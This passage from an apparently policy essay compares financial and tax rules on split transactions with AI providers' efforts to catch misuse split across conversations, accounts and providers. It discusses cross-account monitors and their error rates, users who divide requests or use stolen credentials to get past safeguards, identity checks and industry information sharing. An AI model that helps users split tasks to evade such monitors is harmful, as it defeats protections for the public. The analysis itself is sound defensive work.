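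A group has accumulated enough evidence when its k highest scores add up to more than a set threshold and each exceeds a minimum. As an invented example, suppose k is 3, the threshold is 1.2 and the minimum is 0.3. Three conversations with scores of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.45 total 1.35, so the second model reviews them, although none might have attracted attention alone. The second model runs so rarely that about 99% of requests take hardly any longer than they would with an ordinary monitor.

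The researchers hid simulated hacking campaigns among ordinary conversations. With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the new monitor caught 65.8% of campaigns and an ordinary monitor caught 55%, both at a false positive rate of 1.47%. At a more sensitive setting, the new monitor caught 85% of campaigns and refused something in 4.3% of harmless conversations. The ordinary monitor had to interrupt 9% of them to catch as many campaigns. Grouping also allowed campaigns to be detected about 30% earlier.

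These gains are real but moderate. Brown and colleagues counted a campaign as caught if the monitor refused any one of its harmful requests, which might not be enough to stop it. The monitor's performance also fell as harmless traffic grew, from 81–87% of campaigns caught when there were only 10 harmless conversations per harmful one. It needs the parts of a task to be similar enough to group together, and the researchers say that a determined attacker could still hide some of the evidence. Both monitors used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, as their judge, and a more capable judge might do better. The method also caught some ordinary jailbreaks, because people tried variations of the same jailbreak from different accounts.

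### False alarms at scale

A false positive rate of 1.47% would produce 14,700 false flags in a million harmless conversations, and popular AI services handle enormous numbers of conversations.

Suppose ten campaigns are hidden among that million. At the rates from the experiment, the new monitor would catch six or seven of them and raise about 2,200 false flags for each one it caught. The ordinary monitor would raise as many false flags in total and catch five or six campaigns, so grouping would catch about one more. Even this is probably optimistic, because harmful conversations would be much rarer here than in the experiment, where they made up about 1%.

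If a person spent five minutes checking each false flag, the work would take 1,225 hours, or a week's work for about 30 people. The 10% false positive rate that Pramod and colleagues allowed would produce 100,000 false flags, which would take more than 200 people a week to check.

A provider could tolerate many more mistakes if each one did little harm. Refusing one request is a minor annoyance to most harmless users, who can rephrase it or ask something else. Closing an account, or reporting its owner to the police, is much more serious. It would make sense for a provider to respond to weak evidence with only a refusal or a closer automatic check, and to require much stronger evidence for a ban.

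### Which legal tests could a monitor apply?

The Supreme Court decided Gregory's case more than six years after she sold her shares, and the Tax Court decided Penrod's twelve years after the merger. By then every step was complete, and the judges had contracts, letters and testimony. In Penrod, the taxpayers also had to prove that the tax authorities were wrong. A live monitor has to assess an unfinished series of requests within seconds, without an explanation from the user or information about what happens outside the provider's service.

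The binding commitment test would be of little use to a monitor because users of AI models rarely commit themselves to a next request. The nearest equivalent is a plan that a user gives an AI agent to carry out. The provider can refuse an openly harmful plan at the start, but if the user keeps the overall plan elsewhere, the monitor has no commitment to find.

The end result test is closer to what a sequential monitor does, since both concern the goal behind a series of steps. But a tax court knows the end result and has to decide whether the taxpayer intended it, while a monitor has to guess both. Many requests are dual-use, so a nurse and a poisoner might ask the same questions for some time before one of them asks something revealing. The Penrod court had to rely on outside evidence to establish what the group intended, which a monitor usually doesn't have.

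The interdependence test looks more practical, because a monitor can often see from the requests themselves whether they fit together. One piece of code may be useless without another, or a question may make sense only as a follow-up to the last. But interdependence is also normal in honest work, such as a student's programming project. A monitor could use the test to decide which requests to read together, but judging whether the combined task is harmful would require working out what someone could do with all the answers.

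The cross-account monitor in the 2026 experiments divides the work in a similar way, except that it groups conversations by similarity. Similarity is much quicker to compute than interdependence, but it is a rough substitute. Two strangers with the same homework send similar but unrelated requests, while two essential parts of one harmful task may look different. A better monitor might use similarity to find candidates and then have the second AI model check whether they depend on one another.

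A bank can add two $6,000 deposits and get $12,000, but an AI provider cannot total requests so easily, because two slightly suspicious ones may add up to a dangerous capability or to nothing at all. The leakage measure of Glukhov and colleagues is closer to a running total, since it tracks how near a user has come to a forbidden answer. But to calculate it, a provider has to know which answer to protect and estimate what the user already believed. That may be feasible for a short list of especially dangerous questions, but not for misuse in general.

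Providers could borrow more from the offense of structuring by writing usage policies that forbid dividing a request to get past a safeguard, whatever the final purpose. They could then act on evidence of evasion without first proving what the user meant to do with the answers. This would be most useful when the attempt is visible, for example when a user asks for something openly, is refused, and then asks for it in pieces.

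Such a rule would also catch some people who mean no harm, including a biologist who splits up a legitimate question because the filter is too strict. Like Ginsburg's shopkeeper, the biologist has evaded a control without committing any other offense. A provider could offer the biologist a way to apply for access. It would also need to distinguish evasion from ordinary caution. The October 2025 guidance to banks suggests, by analogy, that a request close to the limit of what a policy allows should not by itself count as evidence that the user is trying to get around the policy.

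## Identifying users and sharing information between firms

A court or a monitor can judge several steps together only if it knows they are connected. Compliance Alliance's *Heard it Through the FI Portal* (2026) describes a fraud in which one institution sees the account opening, another the login, a third the transfer and a fourth the withdrawal. The institutions often discover the connection too late to recover the money, if they discover it at all. American law gives banks and investigators several ways to connect such steps. AI providers have partial equivalents, but these have far fewer participants and weaker legal protection.

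### Customers, owners and reports to the government

Before an American bank opens an account, it has to collect the customer's name, address, date of birth and identification number, and verify the customer's identity. If someone has accounts at two banks, both banks therefore hold the same details about that person, and an investigator who obtains both sets of records can match them. The identity check may not expose a crime by itself, since a money launderer can have genuine documents.

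People who act through companies are harder to match. Suppose one person owns three companies, each with an account at a different bank and each receiving payments that look normal for its business. The banks see three unrelated customers. According to GAO's *Illicit Finance* (2026), most American jurisdictions do not require a company to disclose who owns or controls it when it is formed or afterwards.

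In 2021 Congress tried to fill this gap with the Corporate Transparency Act. It required companies to tell FinCEN who their beneficial owners were, meaning anyone who held at least 25% of the company or had substantial control over it. FinCEN put the names, birth dates, addresses and document numbers into a nonpublic database. Law enforcement agencies could apply to search it, and a bank could use it with the company's consent. An investigator looking at one of the three companies could then have found the owner's name and searched for the other two.

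In March 2025 FinCEN exempted all American companies from reporting their ownership, along with all American owners, which cut the number of entities covered from about 32.5 million to 124,000. The U.S. Treasury announced on August 11, 2026 that the exemption was permanent, calling the requirement a burden on millions of law-abiding business owners (*FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements*, 2026). The rule took effect three days later (Bisanz, Resnikoff and Barganz, *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*). Foreign companies registered in the United States still have to report their foreign owners, but not their American ones.

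FinCEN will also delete what Americans have already reported. Only about 15,000 of the roughly 16.4 million reports in the database in March 2026 came from foreign companies, so little will remain. Butler Snow's *FinCEN Finalizes Changes to the Corporate Transparency Act* cautions that American companies may not be permanently free of the reporting requirement. Congress has not repealed the act, and a later administration could try to restore the requirement, though it would have to collect the data again.

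The register never had a proper test. Only six agencies joined the pilot program, and three have since left. The agencies' searches of the register fell sharply in October 2024 and generally stayed low. FinCEN blames lawsuits, program changes and the exemption, but the fall began before the first court ruling it mentions, so these cannot fully explain it.

Suspicious activity reports are a much larger source of information. A bank that suspects a customer of crime must file one with FinCEN. Staff at 464 government agencies can search these reports, so they can combine reports from banks that didn't know of each other's suspicions. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in that fiscal year and 21.5 million reports of large cash transactions.

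Under section 314(a) of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, an agency with credible evidence of money laundering or terrorism can also start with a suspect's name and have FinCEN ask financial institutions whether they have dealt with that suspect. In fiscal 2025, FinCEN sent requests about 6,883 people and organizations. In response, 13,887 institutions returned 64,259 positive responses, or about nine per subject, which no single bank could have assembled from its own records.

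### Sharing between banks

Section 314(b) of the same act lets banks share information with each other directly. Without it, a suspicious customer might sue a bank for telling a competitor about them. FinCEN's *Information Sharing Under Section 314(b)* describes the section as a "safe harbor from liability" for institutions that share information to identify and report possible money laundering or terrorist activity. McDermott's *FinCEN clarifies the scope of Section 314(b)* (2026) adds that the section protects a bank that does not notify the person concerned.

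According to Compliance Services Group's *Updated 314(b) Fact Sheet*, which describes guidance from 2020, a bank gets the protection only if it registers with FinCEN, checks that the other bank has registered too, uses the information only for permitted purposes and has procedures to protect it. Participation is voluntary, so a registered bank can decline to answer.

FinCEN replaced that guidance in June 2026 to make clear that banks may share information about suspected fraud. The U.S. Treasury's examples of what they can share include camera footage, IP addresses, and signs such as a new payee followed by a large transfer. One bank might notice that kind of transfer and send the IP address used to log in to the bank that received the money. The second bank could then find the same address on several accounts in different names, which neither bank could have discovered alone.

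A bank can send a warning even if it has no reason to think that the suspect is the other bank's customer. The recipient may use the warning to decide whether to open or keep an account, but it makes that decision itself. It is not allowed to see the sender's suspicious activity report, which stays confidential. Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Expands Section 314(b) Information-Sharing Guidance to Incorporate Fraud* notes that the 2026 guidance did not change the law. Clyde & Co's *FinCEN Issues New Guidance on Section 314(b) Information Sharing* (2026) warns that banks that share information outside the program have to consider other privacy laws, and that those that share it abroad face foreign laws as well.

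Use of the program is growing, but unevenly. According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2024* (2025) and its successor, the number of registered institutions rose from more than 6,100 in fiscal 2024 to more than 7,200 in fiscal 2025, and suspicious activity reports that mentioned 314(b) rose from 48,223 to more than 65,480. About 1,690 institutions filed such reports in each year, so the increase came from banks that were already using the program. In fiscal 2025, fewer than a quarter of registered institutions mentioned it in a report, and these reports were only about 1.4% of the total, although banks may share information that never leads to a report.

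### Results and costs

Investigators use bank filings heavily, but more often to develop a case than to begin one. In fiscal 2025, 88.6% of the cases opened by the tax authority's criminal investigators had at least one filing about the main subject. Only 11.7% of investigations began with a filing. The Cato Institute (2026) cites the 11.7% figure in questioning whether the system is effective. That figure undervalues the filings because it leaves out cases where, for example, an informant names a suspect and bank reports then show where the money went. The 88.6% figure overstates their value, because with more than 20 million cash reports a year, many business owners will have a filing in the database whether or not it helps an investigation.

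Nobody seems to know how many suspicious activity reports are useful. American Banker's *Justice Department must say what it does with SARs, GAO says* reports that FinCEN gets limited data from law enforcement on this. GAO found that the Justice Department's first annual statistics on the use of bank reports left out two agencies that track some of their use. The data on cash transaction reports is better, and GAO found that law enforcement used FinCEN's search system to access about 5.4% of those filed from 2014 through 2023. A bank can't know in advance which reports will be needed, but the rest still cost money to file and contain private information.

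Sharing information quickly has the clearest benefit when money is stolen. Victims and their banks can report an online theft to FinCEN's Rapid Response Program, which contacts its counterparts abroad. In fiscal 2025, people reported $362.6 million in losses to the program. Its partners froze $182.2 million of this, and victims got back $95.5 million during the year. This works because a bank can freeze a transfer it has already received, whereas an AI provider cannot take back an answer.

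An older estimate quoted by Money Laundering News puts compliance at roughly 1–2% of financial institutions' operating costs. RegReport's *Smaller banks pay more for BSA compliance* (2020) gives GAO's breakdown for 11 institutions: identity checks accounted for 29% of compliance costs and reporting for 28%. The number of suspicious activity reports has doubled from 2.4 million in fiscal 2020, so these figures may not describe current costs well.

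Some honest customers lose their accounts because it can make sense for a bank to close an account that would be expensive to investigate. A bank that misses a criminal risks a penalty (FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in penalties in fiscal 2025), while one that wrongly drops an honest customer loses only that customer's business.

There is little data on how often this happens. According to the Marijuana Herald's *FinCEN Releases Latest Cannabis Banking Data, Raising Questions Over Reporting Rules* (2025), about 13% of suspicious activity reports on cannabis businesses record that the bank ended the relationship. This is weak evidence about customers in general, because cannabis businesses are unusual in conflicting with federal law and one customer can be the subject of several reports. FinCEN has acknowledged the wider problem. Orrick's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Modernize AML/CFT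 Program Requirements* (2026) describes a proposal that would let banks spend less on low-risk customers and is meant to help them serve people with little access to banking.

### Checking who uses an AI model

An AI provider may know a customer only by an email address and a payment method, which are not enough to establish that two accounts belong to the same person. Sun and colleagues proved in August 2026 that without reliable links between accounts, one provider's monitoring cannot provide strong protection while keeping wrongful blocks rare.

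Identity checks are the most direct way to create such links. In April 2025 OpenAI introduced a check for organizations that wanted to use some of its more advanced models in their own software. A representative had to show a government ID, which could verify only one organization every 90 days. The 90-day limit matters as much here as the ID requirement, because it makes a new identity harder to obtain after a ban.

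A provider can also reward users for identifying themselves. A trusted-access program relaxes some safeguards for people whose identity and work the provider has checked. OpenAI announced one for life scientists with GPT-5 in August 2025, and one for cybersecurity in February 2026. OpenAI limited the life science program to established customers and reviewed their intended use and security before granting access. In the cybersecurity program, individuals could verify their identity, and companies could apply for a whole team.

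Such a program gives a biologist with a legitimate question an alternative to splitting it up. It also lets the provider be stricter with everyone else, because fewer legitimate users depend on the default settings. Approved users keep the same identity over time, so the provider can review their requests as a series.

Checking a customer's identity does not establish who is using the account. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes hackers who stole companies' credentials for AI services and used one of the credentials for about three weeks to attack other organizations. An identity check on that account would have confirmed only that it belonged to a real company.

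A good professional record is not conclusive either. One of the attackers in the same report claimed to have earned legitimate rewards for reporting security flaws to two of the companies the attacker had broken into. This person might have looked suitable for trusted access to a cybersecurity model. A provider therefore has to keep monitoring approved users, though it can use a different threshold.

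Resellers create a problem much like that of the three companies with one owner. If a business buys access to a model and resells it, the provider sees one customer, however many people use the model. The platform that resold AI access to life scientists was one such reseller. A provider could require resellers to identify their own users, which would be a private version of beneficial-ownership reporting. Like the public version, it would be of little use if most resellers were exempt.

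### What AI companies tell each other

The main channel between AI companies is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information. The agreement, which the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes as narrow in scope, is intended for risks to national security and public safety, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and advanced cyberattacks.

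The agreement lets members share three kinds of information: weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks; threats; and dangerous capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum defines threats as attempts to gain unauthorized access to models or manipulate them, and members can include information about the people responsible. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine purposes for which a recipient may use the information, all related to safety or security.

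| | Banks under section 314(b) | Members of the Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | More than 7,200 registered institutions | Six companies |
| Typical subject | A suspicious person, account or transaction | A weakness in a model, a threat to it or a dangerous capability |
| Permitted use | Identifying and reporting suspicious activity, and deciding whether to deal with a customer | Nine safety and security purposes, such as improving monitors and testing models |
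| Legal protection | A federal statute limits liability | An agreement designed to protect intellectual property and comply with competition law |

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged information about security vulnerabilities, as well as collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They had also used their information-sharing agreement to develop guidance and test data on dual-use requests in biology and cybersecurity. Such sharing can improve every member's safeguards, but it concerns methods more than customers, so it does little to help firms connect the parts of a task split across their models.

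The agreement might not cover many split tasks. A set of permitted requests that together amount to fraud is not an attack on a model, and it is usually not a threat to national security. A member could more easily justify sharing what it knows about a user seeking help with a biological weapon. The Forum plans to include other leading AI companies and is exploring ways to share information with governments.

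Members also share information outside the agreement. OpenAI says in its February 2025 report that it banned accounts linked to romance scams and shared its findings with other companies. Meta then investigated and traced the activity to what appeared to be a new scam compound in Cambodia. In another case, Meta supplied the lead and OpenAI banned the accounts. AI companies may see such operations earlier than social media companies do. Anthropic, quoted by WDBO, says that social media companies can detect an influence operation once its posts are circulating, but "we may see it on Claude while the operation is still being built."

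How much would it help to share suspicions about individual users? Suppose that one user in 100,000 is working on a harmful task, and that each provider's monitor flags 80% of such users and 4% of harmless ones. If the monitors make their mistakes independently, the chance that a flagged user is harmful is as follows:

| Providers that flagged the user | Chance that the user is harmful |
|---|---|
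| One | About 1 in 5,000 |
| Two | About 1 in 250 |
| Three | About 1 in 14 |

Each additional flag makes the evidence roughly 20 times stronger. Even three flags would not justify a ban, but they would be a good reason for someone to read the conversations. In practice the gain would be smaller, because monitors at different companies tend to make the same mistakes. For example, a harmless virologist might set off all three. A user whose requests look innocent at every company would produce no flags to share.

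### One actor, two providers

The best-known connection between two providers' cases came from a published report. In 2024, OpenAI disrupted an influence operation that it called A2Z. In a report that the AI Incident Database dates to April 23, 2025, Anthropic described a commercial "influence-as-a-service" operation that had used Claude to run more than a hundred social media bots promoting its clients' political views. That October, OpenAI said that the operation Anthropic had described was linked to the same actor as A2Z, and that Anthropic's timely and detailed reporting had enabled it to make the connection.

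Public reports can therefore serve some of the purpose of 314(b) without a registration system or a special law. They also reach companies outside the Forum. But Anthropic published its report after it had found the operation and banned the accounts, so the connection did not help stop the operation. The connection was also between two operations by the same actor, not between parts of one task.

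A private warning in 2024 might have helped Anthropic look for this actor sooner. But the Forum's agreement did not yet exist, and political influence for hire is not among the risks it emphasizes. Banks can share a suspicion while a scheme is in progress, without alerting the suspect. A public report normally comes later, and the people it describes can read it.

### Privacy, competition and exclusion

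Conversations with an AI model can reveal more than bank records, including illnesses, legal troubles and unpublished research. Sharing these conversations among companies would expose many people who have done nothing wrong. Identity checks could also deter innocent people, who may not want to attach a passport to a sensitive medical question. Sun and colleagues also acknowledge that strong identity systems reduce access and privacy.

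Providers can often share useful information without sharing conversations. While investigating accounts that may have been linked to North Korea, OpenAI found previously unknown web addresses that hosted malicious programs. It removed identifying details and submitted the addresses to an online scanning service, and several security companies' products now detect the programs. Where a person's identity matters, section 314(a) could serve as a more limited model than a common database. An agency with credible evidence about a suspect could ask every provider about that person, and the providers would reveal nothing about anyone else.

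This reply is less convincing for split tasks than for ordinary crime, because a carefully divided task may not produce a suspect in time. Finding such tasks in advance would require comparing many innocent people's requests across companies, which is what the privacy objection is about. Providers could limit these comparisons to a few extremely dangerous subjects and accept that they will miss most other split tasks.

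Competition law is another difficulty, because AI providers are rivals, and rivals who exchange information about customers or agree not to serve someone may be accused of acting as a cartel. To address this, the Forum limits both what members share and how they may use it. The rules for banks also leave each bank to decide separately whether to keep a customer. AI companies could likewise share the facts behind a ban without agreeing that everyone should impose one.

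The Forum says that information sharing quickly loses its value when companies fear legal liability, regulatory penalties or a competitive disadvantage, and it calls for clearer legal protections. A statute modeled on 314(b) could supply them. The statute should probably not copy the protection for banks that never notify the customer, at least not without a way to correct mistakes. OpenAI lets users appeal its bans, but an appeal to one company is of limited use if the accusation has already reached others.

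Wrongful bans would also become more serious. Suppose that each of five providers wrongly bans one harmless user in 1,000, and that their mistakes are independent. Almost no harmless users would lose access to all five, but if the providers adopted each other's bans, about one in 200 would. Losing access to every provider could be much worse than a refused request for a researcher whose work depends on these models.

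Trusted access can help such researchers, but mostly those who can prove their credentials. A large university can vouch for its scientists, while an independent security researcher or a student in a poorer country may have no institution to do so. Providers could accept other evidence, such as published work or a reference, and offer partial access to people they cannot fully verify. Reviewing each case takes staff time, and experience with banks suggests that companies will turn away customers who cost more to check than they bring in, unless someone gives them a reason not to.

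### Models without customers

None of these measures affects someone who runs an open-weight model on a private computer, even if the model's developer shares information with other companies. Meta, for instance, belongs to the Forum and releases open-weight models. In its February 2025 report, OpenAI describes a group, probably from China, that used ChatGPT to debug code for a social media monitoring tool. According to the group's sales material, the tool had sent reports on protests in Western countries to Chinese security services. The code mostly relied on Meta's Llama 3.1. OpenAI banned the accounts but could not see whether or where anyone ran the tool, and Meta would have no record of how a downloaded copy of Llama was used.

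The same group also referred to models from the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek, neither of which is a Forum member. A user can therefore avoid the agreement by choosing a nonmember's hosted model, without downloading anything. Adding members would reduce this problem, but Chinese and American companies may be reluctant to share information about users who work for either government.

Still, OpenAI learned about the surveillance tool because the tool's developers asked ChatGPT for help with the code. As long as users need a hosted model for some part of a task, at least one provider receives that part and may notice something worth sharing. If users no longer need hosted models, identity checks will protect only against people who still choose them for convenience.

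## Common minimum standards

Monitoring and information sharing are meant to reveal how the parts of an activity fit together. Governments can also change the rules so that people gain less by dividing an activity or moving part of it. One way is to set a common minimum standard for every regime, so that none is more lenient than that minimum. The other is a linking rule, which lets regimes keep different rules but makes one regime's treatment of an activity depend on another's.

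### A floor for bank guarantees

After the financial crisis, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international capital standards, closed the gap that had made conduits profitable. Its standards convert a guarantee into an equivalent amount of lending by multiplying it by a percentage, and then charge capital on the result. Under Basel II's standard method, the percentage for a short-term liquidity guarantee was 20%. The committee's *Enhancements to the Basel II Framework* (2009) raised it to 50%, and its *Revisions to the Securitisation Framework* (2014) raised it to 100% from 2018. For a guarantee that covers 100 of ordinary loans and is as risky as those loans, the required capital changed as follows:

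| International standard | Share of the guarantee that counts as lending | Capital required |
|---|---|---|
| Basel II | 20% | 1.6 |
| 2009 revision | 50% | 4 |
| 2014 revision, from 2018 | 100% | 8 |

The United States acted sooner. In 2009 its accounting board began requiring a company to put a conduit on its books if the company controlled the conduit and could suffer significant losses from it. The previous test was who bore most of the expected loss, and banks could no longer keep a conduit off their books by selling a tiny slice of that loss. In January 2010 the banking agencies withdrew the exclusion for conduits, which they had made permanent in 2004. Later international rules also made banks hold enough cash and easily sold assets to last 30 days if investors renewed none of a conduit's maturing paper.

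A bank can still run a conduit, but it now needs a reason other than saving capital. The market for conduit paper shrank, but investors had fled before any of these rules existed, so the decline is weak evidence that they worked. Spain and Portugal had always required full capital and had no conduits, which is better evidence that a minimum standard works. However, the full international charge did not take effect until more than ten years after the first conduits failed.

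### A linking rule for the hybrid loan

The hybrid loan, which Country B treated as a loan and Country A as a share, needs a different remedy because neither classification is clearly wrong. Under the linking rules that the OECD recommended in 2015, the two countries can go on disagreeing. Country B, where the payer is, acts first: if Country A doesn't tax the payment, Country B refuses the deduction. If Country B has no such rule, Country A taxes the payment. With the earlier figures (B Co earns 100 and pays A Co 50, and both countries tax at 30%), the results are:

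| Who has a linking rule | Tax in Country B | Tax in Country A | Left for the companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither country | 15 | 0 | 85 |
| Country B only | 30 | 0 | 70 |
| Country A only | 15 | 15 | 70 |
| Both countries | 30 | 0 | 70 |

One country can therefore close the gap alone, which is a great advantage over a shared floor. If both countries have the rule, they need an order for applying it. Otherwise, Country B could refuse the deduction while Country A also taxed the payment, and the group would pay 45 and keep only 55.

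A linking rule requires information about the other regime. For a simple hybrid loan, Country B can find most of it in Country A's published law and can make B Co supply the rest before allowing the deduction. The imported mismatch is harder because Country C's tax office has to trace money through the whole group to discover that ordinary interest paid to B Co is covering a hybrid payment from B Co to A Co. If it does, the OECD's recommendations let Country C refuse the deduction. The EU required its members to adopt rules of this kind, in most cases from 2020.

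### A 15% minimum tax

The global minimum tax combines a floor with a linking rule. It applies to multinational groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million. The minimum rate of 15% applies separately in each country where a group operates, so a group cannot offset low taxes in one country with high taxes in another. The OECD's *Minimum Tax Implementation Handbook (Pillar Two)* (2023) explains that countries do not have to adopt the tax, but those that do must follow the agreed rules.

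Suppose that a group earns 100 in a country that taxes it at 5%. It is 10 percentage points below the minimum. The top-up does not apply to all of the profit, because the rules exclude a fixed return on the group's payroll and tangible assets in that country. This leaves a country some room to attract real factories and offices, and directs the tax at profits that are easier to move, such as income from patents. If the exclusion covers 20 of the 100, the top-up is

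(15% − 5%) × (100 − 20) = 8.

The group pays 13 in total, including the 5 it has already paid. If it had no payroll or assets there, it would pay the full 15.

The low-tax country has the first right to collect the 8, through a domestic top-up tax. If it doesn't have one, the parent company's country can collect. If that country hasn't adopted the tax either, a backstop rule lets other countries where the group operates collect the 8, for example by refusing deductions. The group pays the same amount whichever country collects, so a low-tax country that doesn't charge the top-up loses the revenue without becoming more attractive.

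The United States objected to the backstop in particular. A&O Shearman's *The side by side package and the global minimum tax* explains that other countries could have used it to tax an American group's US profits even though the United States had not adopted the system. President Trump withdrew from the agreement in January 2025, and his administration threatened retaliation.

In January 2026, the 147 countries and jurisdictions in the OECD's tax group agreed on a compromise, which the OECD's *International community agrees way forward on global minimum tax package* (2026) calls a "side by side" arrangement. Groups with an American parent can opt out of both the parent-country rule and the backstop for financial years starting from 2026. The justification is that American law already taxes their domestic and foreign profits at a comparable minimum. According to Mayer Brown's *OECD Pillar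 Two side by side system and new safe harbors* (2026), the United States was the only country that qualified when the deal was announced, although others can apply. American groups must still follow the full rules for 2024 and 2025.

The exemption does not cover domestic top-up taxes. A country that exempted American groups from its own top-up would even lose recognition for that tax. In the example, the results are now:

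| Parent company | Does the low-tax country have a domestic top-up? | Who can collect the 8? |
|---|---|---|
| In a country that has adopted the minimum tax | Yes | The low-tax country |
| In a country that has adopted the minimum tax | No | The parent's country |
| In the United States, with the exemption | Yes | The low-tax country |
| In the United States, with the exemption | No | Nobody under the minimum tax, though American tax may apply |

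The last row shows a new gap. Mayer Brown says some groups might move their headquarters to the United States. The OECD's *Tax Challenges Arising from the Digitalisation of the Economy* (2026) commits its members to review, by 2029, any such moves and any shifting of profits to low-tax countries without a domestic top-up tax. The deal also lets countries keep certain tax incentives for real investment, up to a limit based mainly on payroll and assets.

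The minimum tax has nonetheless survived the withdrawal of the largest economy. The Irish Times' *OECD 'top-up' corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026) reports that Ireland, long known for its low corporate tax, expects the 15% rate to raise €5 billion in 2027 and €3 billion a year in the longer term. In the International Bar Association's *Unpicking Pillar Two*, Zorka Milin, who campaigns for corporate transparency, says the compromise "simultaneously waters down and preserves" the minimum tax, which seems right.

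### The case against harmonization

Riles argued in 2014 that making rules the same everywhere usually fails to stop regulatory arbitrage, although many regulators assume nothing else can. Governments disagree about the common rule because each wants to protect its own industry. If they agree, legislatures may refuse to enact the result, as happened in the United States with Basel II. Even identical rules achieve little if supervisors enforce them differently. Negotiators also write rules to address the last crisis while financiers are already looking for new gaps, and a common rule can become a new boundary to work around. After governments tightened the rules for banks, for instance, financiers moved business to "shadow banks", institutions that those rules did not cover.

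Riles also thinks that common standards can do harm even when countries succeed in adopting them. If every country regulates its banks in the same way, the same mistake can cause banks to fail everywhere. Canada and Japan, which had not fully adopted the dominant approach, came through the 2008 crisis better than many other countries. Some differences between laws also reflect what a political community values, so removing them can be harmful too.

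Riles's alternative comes from conflict of laws, the body of law that decides whose rules apply when several countries have a claim. Suppose Kazakhstan had the world's most lenient rules for banks that hold other firms' assets. A New York bank would gain little from those rules if it had to move its staff there, but a great deal if it only had to record its trades through a small Kazakh office. The courts that would hear a dispute determine which of these is necessary, and they usually let the parties choose the governing law. Riles wants courts also to consider who would bear the losses, such as American taxpayers, and to decide issue by issue whether the parties' choice should stand. Kazakhstan's law would stay the same, but relying on it would become more expensive and less certain to work.

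This approach needs no treaty or new statute, and it could discourage harmful arbitrage while leaving harmless differences alone. Anna Gelpern, reviewing the article for Jotwell in 2014, found it exciting but doubted that the approach would be so easy to adopt. Courts and regulators that value stability would have to accept disruption and much more work. Gelpern also questioned whether deciding case by case would give a voice to people left out of international negotiations, since those most likely to be heard already have influence in global finance.

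The history of conduits supports both sides. Common rules did close the gap, contrary to the most pessimistic reading of Riles, but they took a decade and applied only to banks. Conflict of laws works best when someone brings a dispute between known parties, so it could help decide which country's AI law applies to a company that serves customers abroad. It would do little about an anonymous user committing fraud, because fraud is already illegal almost everywhere and the difficulty is detecting it.

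### Which AI floors bind in 2026?

The EU has the most demanding minimum standards. Since August 2025, its AI Act has imposed duties on companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that breach them. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers must evaluate these models, including by trying to provoke unsafe behavior, and must reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 describes how to comply. Meta declined to sign the code but must still comply with the act.

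California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It requires the largest developers of these models to publish and follow a safety framework and to report critical incidents. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is due to take effect in January 2027.

Few other places have anything similar. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined the EU and 19 countries without a leading AI developer. Sixteen of the twenty had provisions in at least three of the four areas studied, such as risk assessment and incident reporting, but only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, none of the countries required developers to evaluate their models. Almost none of the bodies set up to evaluate models had the power to act on what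 they found.

The broadest recent agreement is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of November 9, 2026. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that six countries and ten companies signed it, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The signers promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. This resembles the outcome Lancieri expected, in which countries with similar interests form clubs while others stay out.

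| Floor | Is it binding in 2026? | Does it expressly require testing with other companies' models? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, for models offered in the EU | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Only as a voluntary way to comply with the act | No, but it treats access to other AI models as a possible source of risk |
| California's Senate Bill 53 | Yes, for large developers | No |
| Paris Call | No | No |

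None of these minimum standards clearly requires the combined testing that Jones and colleagues recommend. The Code of Practice comes closest, because it calls for developers to test models with the methods that realistic attackers would use, and those attackers can combine models. A regulator could reasonably read this as covering combinations, but a developer could test its model alone and still claim to have followed the text.

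Incident reporting has a similar weakness. Schwab and colleagues cite Gomez and colleagues, who compared the Californian and European rules and found no mechanism for adding up related incidents that each fall below the reporting threshold. If a split task did a little harm at each of several companies, perhaps none of them would have to report anything.

These laws also set a different kind of minimum from the banking and tax rules. A bank has to hold capital equal to at least 8% of its risk-weighted assets, and a multinational has to pay at least 15% tax. An AI developer mostly has to follow a process of testing the model, deciding what level of risk is acceptable, and documenting the decision. Two providers can comply fully and still refuse different requests. Even if every country adopted the EU's rules, users could still choose the provider that was more lenient on a particular question.

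A law may not influence what companies do outside its jurisdiction. Schwab and colleagues describe two opposing views. One is that a company can give European customers the required documents and offer the same model elsewhere with much less disclosure. The other is that companies that sign the Code will follow it everywhere, because its safety measures apply to the model itself and customizing a model for each market would be expensive. The second view seems more plausible for refusals that developers train into a model than for monitors, which a company can adjust by country.

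A stricter minimum standard would list requests that every provider must refuse. This might be feasible for a few subjects, such as help with biological weapons, and a user would then need an unregulated model for any part of a task on the list. But the list would not stop a task whose parts all look harmless to every provider.

### When a weak floor makes things worse

Often one company develops a general AI model and another adapts it for a particular use, such as medicine. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) study what happens when a regulator sets a minimum level of safety for one or both companies.

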